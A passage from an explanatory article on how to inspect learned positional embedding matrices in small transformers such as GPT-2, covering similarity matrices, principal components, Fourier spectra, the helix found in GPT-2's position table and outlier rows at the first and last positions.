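# Inspecting learned positional embeddings in small transformers

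## How a transformer receives position, and how a position matrix is read

A positional embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network adds to its representation of a word or other unit of input to mark that unit's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, for machine translation. Some transformers take their positional vectors from a fixed formula, but many small ones learn one vector for each position during training, along with their other weights. The learned vectors are stored as a table among the model's weights, so anyone can inspect them without running the model.

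In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) examined the position embeddings of several well-known language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They found that GPT-2's table has a periodic pattern across positions, much like the fixed formula's, although nothing in GPT-2's design required it. Such patterns are conspicuous but easy to misread. How much they mean depends on where the vectors enter the computation and on which features of the table would stay the same under a change of coordinates.

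### Attention without position

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. The value of d is 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and 768 in GPT-2 small. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between vectors, and a feed-forward step, which applies the same function to each vector separately.

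In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get the token's query, key and value. To determine how much token i should take from token j, the layer computes an attention score, which is the dot product of i's query and j's key divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function turns all of token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token i is the average of the values using those weights. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The original base model has eight heads per layer, each with d_k = 64.

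Nothing in this recipe uses token order. The score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so shuffling the input leaves each pair's score and attention weight unchanged, and each token gets the same output as before, in a different row. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, write this with a permutation matrix Π, which reorders rows. Replacing the input X with ΠX changes the attention weight matrix A to ΠAΠᵀ. The output is then ΠAΠᵀΠXW_V, where W_V is the value matrix, and because ΠᵀΠ is the identity, this equals Π times the old output. The feed-forward step processes each row separately, so it doesn't affect this result. Such a network treats "the cat chases the dog" as an unordered bag of five words and cannot distinguish it from "the dog chases the cat".

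Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, are an exception because they mask the scores so that no token can attend to a later one. The first token averages over one value, the second over two, and so on, so the computation depends on order to some extent even without position vectors. Dufter and colleagues observe that this kind of mask at least lets a model distinguish directions.

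### The position matrix

The usual remedy in small models is the position matrix P, a table with n rows and d columns, where n is the longest input the model accepts. Row t is the position vector pₜ. If the token at place t has the token vector eₜ, the model passes on the sum

xₜ = eₜ + pₜ

and the first layer never receives the two parts separately. The blog post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* gives a small example. For GPT-2, "Hello my name is Adam" becomes six tokens, because users normally put a marker for the start of a text in front, and the six tokens take places 0 to 5. The token "name" therefore receives row 3. One more word at the front would leave its token vector as it was and give it row 4.

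These tables are small. The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions, has 512 rows of 768 numbers, or 393,216 values in all, according to *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2021). ALBERT, a more compact relative with vectors of 128 numbers, has 65,536. In the simplest case, the values start random and training adjusts them. The method is slightly older than the transformer. Gehring and colleagues had used it in a convolutional network, where, according to Dufter and colleagues, it helped only marginally.

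A learned table has no row for place n or beyond, so the model cannot handle a text longer than the table. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists this limit and the additional parameters among the method's disadvantages, and lists as an advantage that the method imposes no particular form on the position information. The advantage is more interesting to anyone inspecting trained weights, because a pattern in P must come either from training and data or from geometry that any smooth table would share.

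### The sinusoidal encoding as a standard of comparison

Vaswani and colleagues computed their position table from a formula. They grouped the columns in pairs, gave pair i the frequency ωᵢ = 1/10000^(2i/d), and entered sin(ωᵢt) and cos(ωᵢt) in row t. The first pair repeats about every 6.3 (2π) positions, and the wavelength grows by a constant factor from pair to pair, up to roughly 63,000 positions.

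They picked this form for one property in particular. For any fixed step k, the vector at t + k is a linear function of the vector at t. School trigonometry is enough to show it:

sin(ω(t + k)) = sin(ωt) cos(ωk) + cos(ωt) sin(ωk)

cos(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωt) cos(ωk) − sin(ωt) sin(ωk)

The factors cos(ωk) and sin(ωk) depend on the step k but not on the position t, so a single matrix can move every position vector in the table forward by k places. It rotates each pair of columns by its own angle ωk. Vaswani and colleagues hypothesized that this would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position. When they trained a version with a learned table instead, translation quality was nearly identical.

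The frequencies in the sinusoidal encoding are unevenly spread. Idé, Labaien and Chen (2024), in *Improving Transformers Using Faithful Positional Encoding*, calculate that with d = 512 the frequency drops below 2π/512 at about column 245. Over a text of 512 tokens, roughly half of the columns therefore do not complete a cycle, and most of those look like slow drifts or near-constants. Because the sinusoidal encoding is the standard of comparison, its mostly low-frequency content matters when interpreting a learned table that is also mostly low-frequency.

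### The similarity matrix

A table of 512 rows and 768 columns is hard to read directly. The most common way to condense it is to compute the similarity matrix S = PPᵀ, an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of pᵢ and pⱼ. A heat map of S shows which positions have vectors that point in similar directions.

*TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019) derives a closed form for the entries when the encoding is sinusoidal. Each pair of columns with frequency ω contributes sin(ωi)sin(ωj) + cos(ωi)cos(ωj) = cos(ω(i − j)) to the dot product for positions i and j. The dot product is therefore a sum of cosines, one for each frequency, and depends only on the distance D between the two positions.

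A table with only two frequencies, 1 and 0.1, has four columns, and its dot product at distance D is cos(D) + cos(0.1D):

| Distance D | cos(D) | cos(0.1D) | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.9950 | 1.535 |
| 3 | −0.9900 | 0.9553 | −0.035 |
| 6 | 0.9602 | 0.8253 | 1.786 |
| 63 | 0.9859 | 0.9999 | 1.986 |

Similarity falls almost to zero at a distance of three and nearly recovers at six, where the fast wave has nearly completed a cycle. Positions six apart therefore have more similar vectors than direct neighbours do. At a distance of 63, both waves are back near their starting points, and the two vectors are almost indistinguishable. With the full set of frequencies, these rises and falls partly cancel, and in the plots of Yan and colleagues the dot product tends to fall as distance grows, though not at every step. A bright band far from the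 main diagonal of a heat map may therefore just reflect a few strong frequencies, rather than the model treating distant positions as related.

S is shift-invariant when its entries depend only on the distance between the two positions. It is then a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that each of its diagonals is constant. In trained models, S is only approximately shift-invariant. Wennberg and Henter measure how close S is to shift-invariance with R², the share of the variance among its entries that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix accounts for. Replacing each entry of S with the average of its diagonal gives that matrix. An R² of 1 means S is exactly shift-invariant.

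R² needs a baseline because even an untrained table has a similarity matrix that is not far from Toeplitz. Random vectors of equal length in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the matrix has a bright main diagonal and faint noise elsewhere. If the entries of P are independent random numbers with mean zero, R² is about d/(d + n), which is 0.6 for a table of BERT's shape and 0.2 for one of ALBERT's. Shift-invariance also does not imply local smoothness, where neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and the random table lacks it.

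The entries of S near the main diagonal show how smoothly the embeddings change with position. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2s, where s is their dot product. *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (Halvdansson, 2025) uses this identity to show that similarity declines slowly away from the diagonal exactly when the vectors change gradually from one position to the next.

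### Dot product or cosine

Many published heat maps show cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, which makes different models easy to compare, but it discards the lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, yet a key ten times as long produces scores ten times as large, which strongly affects the softmax output. The main diagonal of a cosine plot is always 1, whereas the main diagonal of PPᵀ contains the squared lengths. A table whose vectors grow steadily with position can therefore look perfectly shift-invariant on a cosine plot but not on a plot of PPᵀ.

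The choice between cosine and dot product makes no difference for the sinusoidal encoding, because sin² + cos² = 1 in each pair and so every vector has length √(d/2). For GPT-2 it makes little difference over most of the table. Gibson (2025) plotted the lengths of the position vectors in three sizes of GPT-2 and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Within those first 100, the two measures can give rather different results.

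A component shared by all the position vectors can distort both measures. Suppose each vector is the sum of the same shared component, of length 3, and its own component, of length 1, with all these components orthogonal to each other. Any two vectors then have a dot product of 9 and a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9. The heat map is bright everywhere, even though the components that distinguish the positions are orthogonal. Subtracting the average row of P before computing similarities removes the effect.

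### Singular values and principal components

The singular value decomposition, P = UΣVᵀ, breaks P into separate patterns. Each column of U is a pattern along the position axis, the matching column of V is that pattern's direction in the d-dimensional space, and the matching singular value in Σ is its strength. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of PPᵀ. Subtracting the average row from P first makes the columns of V the principal components of the position vectors, which are the directions along which they vary most, in order of variance.

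A wave of a single frequency takes up two of these patterns, one for its sine and one for its cosine, with about equal strength. Plotted against each other, they trace a circle. The two-frequency table above, with about 100 rows, gives only two such pairs. Within a pair, the starting point on the circle is arbitrary, so the phase of a component carries no information. The sinusoidal shape is also weaker evidence than it looks, because shift-invariance alone pushes components towards sine waves.

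Wang and Chen use the eigenvalues to estimate how many directions a table occupies. They plot the running total of the largest eigenvalues as a share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. They argue that position is one-dimensional, so a few directions should be enough to represent it, and a table that needs many probably holds something besides position. A running total that climbs slowly can be a sign of extra information, but it can also come from noise or from the way the table encodes position. An encoding with many well-separated frequencies traces a one-dimensional curve that bends through many directions, even if it records only position.

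### The Fourier transform along the position axis

The discrete Fourier transform directly measures how strongly a column of P, read as a series of n numbers in order of position, resembles a wave with k cycles over the n positions, for each whole number k. Multiplying the series by cos(2πkt/n) and summing over all positions t gives one number, and doing the same with sin(2πkt/n) gives another. The sum of their squares is the column's power at frequency k. Adding the powers of all d columns at each frequency gives the spectrum of P.

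If the two-frequency table has 100 rows, its fast wave completes 15.9 cycles and its slow one 1.6. The spectrum therefore has one peak around k = 16 and another across k = 1 and 2. Both peaks spread over neighbouring frequencies because neither wave completes a whole number of cycles in the table. A drift from the first row to the last also produces power at the lowest values of k, so a tall peak at k = 1 is poor evidence of a wave.

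One can also apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to the similarity matrix S. Published plots of this transform are easy to confuse with plots of the transform of P's columns, which takes n numbers at a time and has one frequency axis. The transform of S takes an n-by-n matrix and has two axes, one for each of the positions compared. The total power of P's columns at frequency k appears in the transform of S in the cell with frequency k on one axis and −k on the other. A shift-invariant S consists of stripes parallel to the main diagonal, which put nearly all their strength into these cells. Strength in other cells measures how far the table departs from shift-invariance, apart from some spill caused by the edges. Because S is quadratic in P, a wave with twice the amplitude of another has four times its height in the transform of S, so peaks look more dominant there than in a plot of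 column amplitudes.

### Why a single column means little

The shape of a single column of P, such as column 33, plotted against position depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Halvdansson plots three columns from a model of his own, together with their Fourier transforms, and these are useful as examples of how the table's values vary with position.

Suppose we multiply a model's token and position vectors by the same rotation matrix R, and multiply its query, key and value matrices by Rᵀ to compensate. Every query, key and value stays the same, because RRᵀ is the identity. The similarity matrix also stays the same, because PR(PR)ᵀ = PRRᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ. So do the singular values and the patterns in U, and only the directions in V rotate. But the individual columns of P can all change. In the two-frequency table, a 45-degree rotation in the plane of the columns cos(t) and cos(0.1t) replaces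 them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Each of the two columns held a single wave before and now holds a mixture of both. The table contains the same information, but a reader who looks at one column at a time would describe it quite differently.

A rotation can move power at a given frequency from one column to another, but it doesn't change the total across columns. The spectrum summed over all columns is therefore sound to report, whereas the spectrum of a single column, such as column 33, depends on the rotation.

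A Fourier transform along the other axis, across the d numbers of a single position vector, has no meaning for a learned table because training does not fix the order of the columns. The transform would measure how values change from column 33 to column 34, and Halvdansson points out that there is no reason in advance for those two columns to be related. Idé and colleagues do treat the d components of an encoding as points on a line and build a Fourier transform on them, but they are designing the encoding and can choose the order of its components.

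In a real network, layer normalisation limits the freedom to rotate. This step, which rescales vectors between operations, subtracts the mean of a vector's components and multiplies each component by its own learned factor, so the computation depends to some degree on the particular axes. Reordering the columns is still harmless if the factors move with them, and that alone rules out a transform along the d axis.

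### The four terms of an attention score

All of these tools describe P by itself. What a head makes of it depends on the head's own weights. Write M = W_Q W_Kᵀ for the query-key matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights. The attention score between places i and j in the first layer is (eᵢ + pᵢ)M(eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ divided by √d_k, and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

eᵢMeⱼᵀ + eᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMeⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

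The token-to-token term compares two words regardless of their positions. The token-to-position term lets attention from a particular word depend on the position it attends to, and the position-to-token term lets attention from a particular position depend on the word it attends to. The position-to-position term depends only on the two positions, so for each head one can compute it from the weights as a table, PMPᵀ, that is the same for every text.

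Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted the four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked uniform across positions, and they concluded that words and absolute positions are only weakly related. This is plausible for BERT, because its training inputs start at arbitrary points in a document, so almost any word can appear at any position. They then trained a model of the same size without the mixed terms and with separate query and key weights for position. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.96 for the ordinary BERT. But the new model also treated the summary token at the start of each input differently, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to removing the mixed terms.

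The similarity matrix PPᵀ resembles the position-to-position term PMPᵀ, but as Halvdansson notes, the two are equal only if M is the identity, and in a trained head it is not. M has rank at most d_k, so a head with 64-dimensional queries can respond to at most 64 of the directions that P occupies. When Yan and colleagues replaced M with random matrices, the orderly dependence on distance disappeared. Their plot shows that PMPᵀ does not automatically have the pattern of PPᵀ, but because the matrices were untrained, it does not show how training affects that pattern.

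Because M need not be symmetric, it can also separate "three places before" from "three places after", which a symmetric similarity matrix such as PPᵀ cannot do. In the two-frequency table, if M rotates each pair of columns back by one step, so that pᵢM = pᵢ₋₁, the position-to-position term becomes cos(D − 1) + cos(0.1(D − 1)), where D is now the number of places by which j comes before i. This term reaches its maximum of 2 at D = 1, so it favours the token just before the current one, as a previous-token head does. The token six places further back scores 1.786, which is close enough that the model would need larger weights or more frequencies to keep the two apart.

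The expansion is exact for the first attention step of the original transformer, which uses the sum of token and position vectors directly. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before that step, which divides each sum by a number that depends on both the token and the position, so the four terms no longer separate completely. Gibson suggests that the uniform lengths of GPT-2's position vectors may help limit this interference. In later layers, the inputs are already mixtures because the values that a head passes on also contain position vectors, and P affects those layers only through the outputs of earlier layers.

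## GPT-2 small and a two-layer model: position vectors on a helix

The position matrix of GPT-2 small has 1,024 rows and 768 columns, so each position is a point in a 768-dimensional space. In a 2023 post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia found that three principal components account for about 90% of the variance among the rows. In the space of those three components, the points trace a helix, a curve that circles an axis while advancing along it, with the earliest positions at one end and the latest at the other. A table written by hand could instead store the position number in a single column, which would place the points on a straight line and leave the other 767 columns free for information about words.

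Yedidia left position 0 out of the plot because it lies far from the rest. Position 1023, the last, also sits off the curve. In OpenAI's models, the helix frays at its early end. When he dropped the first 100 rows and fitted three new components to the remaining 924, the fraying disappeared and the components accounted for a substantially larger share of the variance. He then analysed the first 100 rows alone and found that the earliest positions are further apart in OpenAI's models. The three components in this second plot were fitted to those rows only, so it isn't an enlargement of the first plot. The early rows evidently vary in directions along which the rest of the table hardly varies.

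The helix is still visible in the middle layers of the network. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran GPT-2 on 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens each and averaged the activations at each position over the passages and over a band of middle layers. Averaging over passages removes most of the effect of particular words. They reduced the averages to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. In every plot, the positions formed an orderly curve. The pattern therefore extends beyond three dimensions, at least in the middle layers, though earlier layers may have added to it. They call the model GPT-2 Large, but they count 12 layers, which matches GPT-2 small.

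### Nine versions of GPT-2

Yedidia repeated the analysis on nine models from TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models. Four were OpenAI's own, from small to XL, and five were replications by a group at Stanford. Eight show a clear helix, but the points for GPT-2 XL, the largest, form only a loosely helical shape. Yedidia had no explanation for this. There is only one trained copy of each OpenAI size, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the model's size or from chance in its training run.

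The Stanford helices are shakier than OpenAI's and have more turns, and three components account for less of their variance. Removing the first 100 rows changes them very little. The Stanford group trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, whereas OpenAI used a private collection, and Yedidia knew of no other difference. According to TransformerLens, the five Stanford models started from different random seeds. If they all differ from OpenAI's models in the same way, the seeds are an unlikely cause, and the training text or settings are more plausible. Either way, GPT-2's design does not determine the number of turns.

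When TransformerLens loads a model, by default it subtracts from each position vector the average of that vector's entries. Layer normalisation would remove this average anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the vectors differ slightly from those in OpenAI's file.

### Waves in the columns and in the similarities

People had noticed parts of this pattern before. A Reddit user had observed that many single columns of P look like sine waves, and Lukas Finnveden had observed that the cosine similarity between rows rises and falls periodically. Yedidia points out that the helix explains both. An ideal helix puts position t at

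pₜ = m + a·t·u + r·cos(ωt)·v + r·sin(ωt)·w

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, a is the advance along the axis per position, r is the radius, ω is the angle turned per position, and m is a fixed vector.

Column c of the table contains entry c of each of these vectors, which is m_c + a·u_c·t + r(v_c cos ωt + w_c sin ωt). A weighted sum of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency is a single shifted wave, so every column of an ideal helix is a straight line plus a wave, with the same wavelength in every column.

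GPT-2 small's largest columns come close to this. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a hand analysis of the model's first layer, plots the 60 columns with the largest values. Some are nearly straight lines, rising or falling. The others are waves with a wavelength of 512 positions, half the table, so the helix makes about two turns. Their starting points are spread almost evenly around the cycle. The waves have nearly straight flanks, like a triangle wave, and the curves compress slightly at both ends of the table. Some columns behave quite differently over the first ten or so positions, which fits the fraying.

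The periodic similarity follows from the same formula. If we count positions from the middle of the table and leave out m, the dot product of pᵢ and pⱼ is

a²ij + r² cos(ω(i − j))

With a wavelength of 512, the cosine is −1 for positions 256 apart, which are on opposite sides of the helix, and 1 for positions 512 apart, a full turn. Even a perfect helix does not have a perfectly shift-invariant similarity matrix, because the product ij in the formula depends on where the two positions are. However, the squared distance between the vectors, a²D² + 2r²(1 − cos ωD), depends only on the number of places D between them.

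In a singular value decomposition of P, about 30 directions capture the matrix very well. The strongest patterns along the position axis are near-sinusoids of different frequencies, a shape that smooth tables tend to produce for general mathematical reasons. Several frequencies can appear even though the plotted columns all seem to repeat every 512 positions, because a triangle wave is a sum of sine waves. The strongest of these has the full wavelength, and the next has a third of the wavelength and a ninth of the height. The irregular early rows probably add more frequencies.

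### Separate directions for words and positions

GPT-2's token and position vectors hardly overlap, so adding them keeps word and position almost as distinct as storing them in separate fields would. If they overlapped more, one word at one position could look like a different word at another. The 30 strongest directions of P coincide mostly with the weakest directions of the token matrix, the table of GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between token and position vectors, and that maximum comes from a "glitch token", an anomalous entry in the vocabulary.

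The top position directions overlap slightly with the few strongest token directions. The overlap is unexplained, but a likely cause is an offset that GPT-2's token vectors share. This offset dominates the strongest token direction and is largest in the columns that also carry position. Because all tokens have the same offset, it doesn't help distinguish them, so the overlap may be harmless.

The position directions also line up with particular columns. The strongest ones have most of their weight on about 40 of the 768 columns, which is surprising because the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) describes the same sparsity in GPT-2 and BERT, and relates it to both models adding position vectors to token vectors. This addition is a reason to keep position and token directions separate, but the two sets can be perpendicular without either lining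 up with the columns. The count of 40 is also approximate. The same post warns that such estimates depend on the plot's settings, and *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports about 55.

Individual columns can matter partly because of layer normalisation's learned factors and partly because of dropout, a training technique that sets a random tenth of the entries to zero. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* suggests, without proof, that dropout is responsible for the many near-copies of a few simple curves, since the model can then lose some columns without losing the position. Dropout could also favour separate columns for words and positions. If a word and a position share columns, they stay perpendicular only because contributions from many columns cancel, and deleting a few entries upsets the cancellation. With separate columns, deleting an entry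 of the word doesn't affect the position. Training the same model without dropout would directly test this inference.

The author also tested whether the small columns matter. Setting all but 60 columns of P to zero left GPT-2's loss, its average prediction error, nearly unchanged. Removing the token vectors' entries from the 30 or so most position-heavy columns even lowered the loss, which is surprising for such a simple edit to a trained model. The suggested explanation is that these entries help GPT-2 produce predictions but are slightly harmful when it reads its input. GPT-2 uses the same token matrix for both, so training cannot change the input copy alone, as the author did.

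The first layer's weights fit this division. Its query and key weights respond strongly to the top position directions, which attention needs in order to compare positions, while its feed-forward weights are largely insensitive to them.

### Vector lengths and layer normalisation

Gibson sees a benefit in position vectors of uniform length because layer normalisation divides the sum of the token vector e and the position vector p by its length. The token's part becomes e/|e + p|, so how strongly a word enters the attention step also depends on the position vector. If e and p are perpendicular, |e + p| is √(|e|² + |p|²), and the dependence on position disappears when |p| is the same everywhere.

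When a token vector of length 3 is added to a perpendicular position vector of the same length, the token's length is 3/√18, or about 0.71, of the sum's length. With a position vector of length 4, the ratio falls to 3/5, or 0.60, so the same word would be noticeably weaker at that position. The small departures from perpendicularity matter less. At a cosine of 0.15 and equal lengths, the sum is only about 7% longer than for exactly perpendicular vectors.

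Gibson's argument identifies a benefit of uniform lengths, but it doesn't establish that training made the lengths uniform for that reason. Uniform lengths also constrain the shape of the curve. On an ideal helix around a straight axis through the origin, the vectors near the two ends are longer than those in the middle, since their squared length is r² + a²t², where r is the radius and a·t is the position along the axis, measured from the origin. If the lengths in GPT-2 are nearly constant, then the advance along the axis is small compared with the radius, the helix narrows towards its ends, or components outside the three-dimensional plot compensate for the variation.

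### The same curve with two layers

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with a feed-forward step. Farrell's *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* examines a much simpler network from the TransformerLens collection, with two attention layers and no feed-forward steps. Its position table has 1,024 rows of 512 entries each. According to TransformerLens, the network was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

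The first two principal components again look like a helix, so a helix can form without many layers or feed-forward steps. The dot product between two rows falls at first as the distance between them grows and then oscillates, as the formula for the helix predicts. Farrell presumes that the helix lets a head's query and key weights use much the same transformation at every position to move a few places back or forward. Vaswani and colleagues expected this advantage from the sinusoidal encoding, but the plots alone cannot confirm that the heads use it.

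The row vectors get shorter over the first positions and then stay roughly the same length, much as in GPT-2. Farrell wonders whether early positions get more training. If every training text fills the whole table, training uses each row equally often, but more tokens can attend to an early position than to a late one. For example, position 100 has 923 later positions, while position 900 has 123. If that number determined the length, the vectors would keep getting shorter through the whole table instead of levelling off after the first positions.

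A better explanation may be that a shift of one position matters more near the start. A token at position 5 can attend to only six tokens, including itself, so moving it one place changes its context considerably, while the same move at position 800 changes almost nothing. The wider spacing of early positions in OpenAI's models is consistent with this. Such precision can't matter very much, though, because GPT-2's output barely changes when each group of ten neighbouring rows is replaced by its average.

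### The first position

Position 0 is an outlier in both models. In the two-layer model, its dot products with nearby rows are small and negative, while those between other neighbouring rows are positive. Farrell considers two possible causes: the model was always trained with a start marker at this position, and the first token is the only one with no earlier tokens to attend to.

The start marker makes row 0 hard to interpret in that model. If the marker appears at position 0 in every text and nowhere else, the network only receives the sum of the marker's token vector and row 0. Adding any vector to one and subtracting it from the other would leave the computation unchanged, so row 0 is partly arbitrary.

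Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the attention sink in GPT-2 small experimentally. The attention sink is the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first position, whatever the text contains. The researchers ran the model on 300 texts of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11, then repeated the measurement after changing one part of the model at a time.

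| Change to the model | Attention to the first position | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Token vector at the first position set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| All feed-forward steps skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Row 1 used in place of row 0 | 0.017 | 3.0% |

Erasing the first token barely changes the sink, but replacing its position vector with the next one nearly removes it. Row 0 is therefore far from the helix for a functional reason. The first layer's feed-forward step, which is largely insensitive to the main position directions, turns row 0 into an activation with very large values in a few columns. In later layers, the keys computed from this activation point in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a fixed vector that a head adds to all its queries, so every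 token's query scores highly against the first position. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed position signals of the first position and another position after the first layer, only 6.2% of the sink remained. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point left 99%, so the later layers depend on the processed version.

These experiments explain what row 0 does in the trained model, but not why training created a sink. Models without a position matrix also have sinks. Ning and colleagues tried each token in the vocabulary of LLaMA, a Meta model that uses rotary encoding, as the first token, and the vast majority produced unusually long activation vectors in the middle layers. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the sink to the asymmetry of the mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, and not to the meaning of the start marker.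 That favours the second of Farrell's two candidates. GPT-2 can easily mark the first position because that position has its own row in the matrix, while a model without a position matrix has to detect it in some other way.

### The last position

Position 1023 is also off the helix in OpenAI's models, and Yedidia did not know why. In the two-layer model, it lies close to the origin of the component plot, near the centre of the helix. Farrell suggests that its vector may not matter, because there is no later token for it to interact with.

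Training changes a row of P because the row affects the model's prediction at its own position and its predictions at later positions that attend to it. The mask prevents any other position from attending to the last one, so the last row is trained only through its own prediction, but that alone can't explain the outlier. Position 1022 has only one later token and position 1021 only two, so if the lack of later tokens were the cause, the last several rows should drift gradually away from the helix. Both authors identify only position 1023 as an outlier.

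An abrupt break at the last row makes more sense if training ignores the prediction at that position. A common way to train such a model is to give it a block of 1,024 tokens and compare the prediction at each position with the next token in the block. The last position has no next token, so the training code drops that prediction. No later position can attend to the last one either, so the gradient for row 1023 is exactly zero and the row is never trained. If the code instead reads 1,025 tokens for each block, the last position has a target and its row should train normally. The explanation therefore depends on a detail of the training code, and for these models it remains an inference.

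Anyone can check the weights for untrained rows, which would still hold their random starting vectors, perhaps shrunk by weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training). Hugging Face's widely used GPT-2 software draws initial weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02 by default, although OpenAI may have used a different value. At 0.02, a row of 768 entries has a length of about 0.55. A small random vector would appear near the origin of a component plot, which agrees with what Farrell found.

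A stricter test of whether row 1023 was trained would be to measure how much of its squared length lies in the 40 position-heavy columns. An untrained row should have only about 5% there, because 40 is about 5% of 768, whereas the trained rows have most of theirs there. Saved checkpoints could settle the question, and TransformerLens provides about 200 for the two-layer model and 600 for each Stanford model. If row 1023 received no gradient, it would point in the same direction at every checkpoint, and only its length could change.

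## Why smooth position vectors look like sinusoids

Principal components take the form of waves whenever the similarity between positions depends only on their distance, whatever the reason for that similarity. The helix in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't show that the model needs waves to keep track of position. The algebra behind this pattern is simplest for positions on a ring, where position 0 comes after the last one and all positions are equivalent.

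### Eight positions on a ring

Suppose there are eight position vectors, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours on the ring and 0 with the other five. Each row of the similarity matrix S is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

The patterns that principal components make along the position axis are eigenvectors of S, which means that multiplying them by S changes their size but not their shape. A wave that completes k cycles round the ring has this property. Its value at position t is cos(θt), where θ = 2πk/8. Row t of S takes the value at t and adds half of the value at each neighbour:

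cos(θt) + ½cos(θ(t − 1)) + ½cos(θ(t + 1)) = (1 + cos θ) cos(θt)

The two neighbours' terms combine because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. The wave keeps its shape and is multiplied by 1 + cos(2πk/8), its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs of equal strength.

| Cycles round the ring | Patterns | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance after centring |
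|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 2.000 | none |
| 1 | cosine and sine | 1.707 | 56.9% together |
| 2 | cosine and sine | 1.000 | 33.3% together |
| 3 | cosine and sine | 0.293 | 9.8% together |
| 4 | alternating signs | 0 | 0% |

Subtracting the average row of P (centring) removes the constant pattern. That leaves 6 of the total of 8, and the slowest pair accounts for 3.41 of those 6, or 57%. Plotting the two components of this pair against each other puts the eight positions at the corners of a regular octagon. The next pair goes round its circle twice, so positions four apart land on the same point.

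The similarities that went into this calculation contain no wave. They fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0 and stay there. The waves come from the symmetry of the ring, and the similarities only determine how strong each wave is. If s(D) is the similarity at distance D on a ring of n positions, the eigenvalue for k cycles is

λₖ = Σ s(D) cos(2πkD/n)

with the sum running over all n steps round the ring. This is the Fourier transform of the similarity curve. A broad, gently sloping curve has little strength at high frequencies, so smooth position vectors have slow waves as their leading components.

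### From a ring to a line

Unlike in the ring example, the first and last positions of a text are not neighbours. Cutting the ring sets two corner entries of S to 0. The components still look like waves, but their eigenvalues no longer come in equal pairs. After centring, the two largest are 1.77 and 1.54, whereas both were 1.71 for the ring. With the positions numbered 1 to 8, the strongest pattern is sin(2πt/9), which completes nearly one cycle.

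The farther similarity reaches, the less of a cycle the slowest component completes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) solves the case where similarity falls exponentially, as exp(−|D|/σ), along a line from −1 to 1. The slowest component is then a sine wave sin(kx), whose wavenumber k satisfies k = π − arctan(σk). For a short reach of σ = 0.1, the wave completes 0.91 of a cycle over the line. For σ = 1 it completes 0.65, and for σ = 10 it completes 0.52. When similarity extends across the whole table, the slowest component is therefore close to a half-cycle, with one extreme at the start and the opposite extreme at the end. The components after it complete about one cycle, one and a half, two and so on.

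Plotting two such components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Plotting a half-cycle of a cosine against a full cycle gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. The first two components of a smooth table on a line would therefore normally form an open arc. A circle requires a sine and a cosine of the same frequency and similar strength, and positions on a line don't guarantee such a pair.

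### A bound for any smooth similarity matrix

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) proves a related theorem about position means without requiring shift-invariance. A position mean is the average internal activation at a given position over many texts, minus the overall average. At GPT-2's input, the position means are almost equal to the rows of P minus their average, because the average token vector hardly varies with position.

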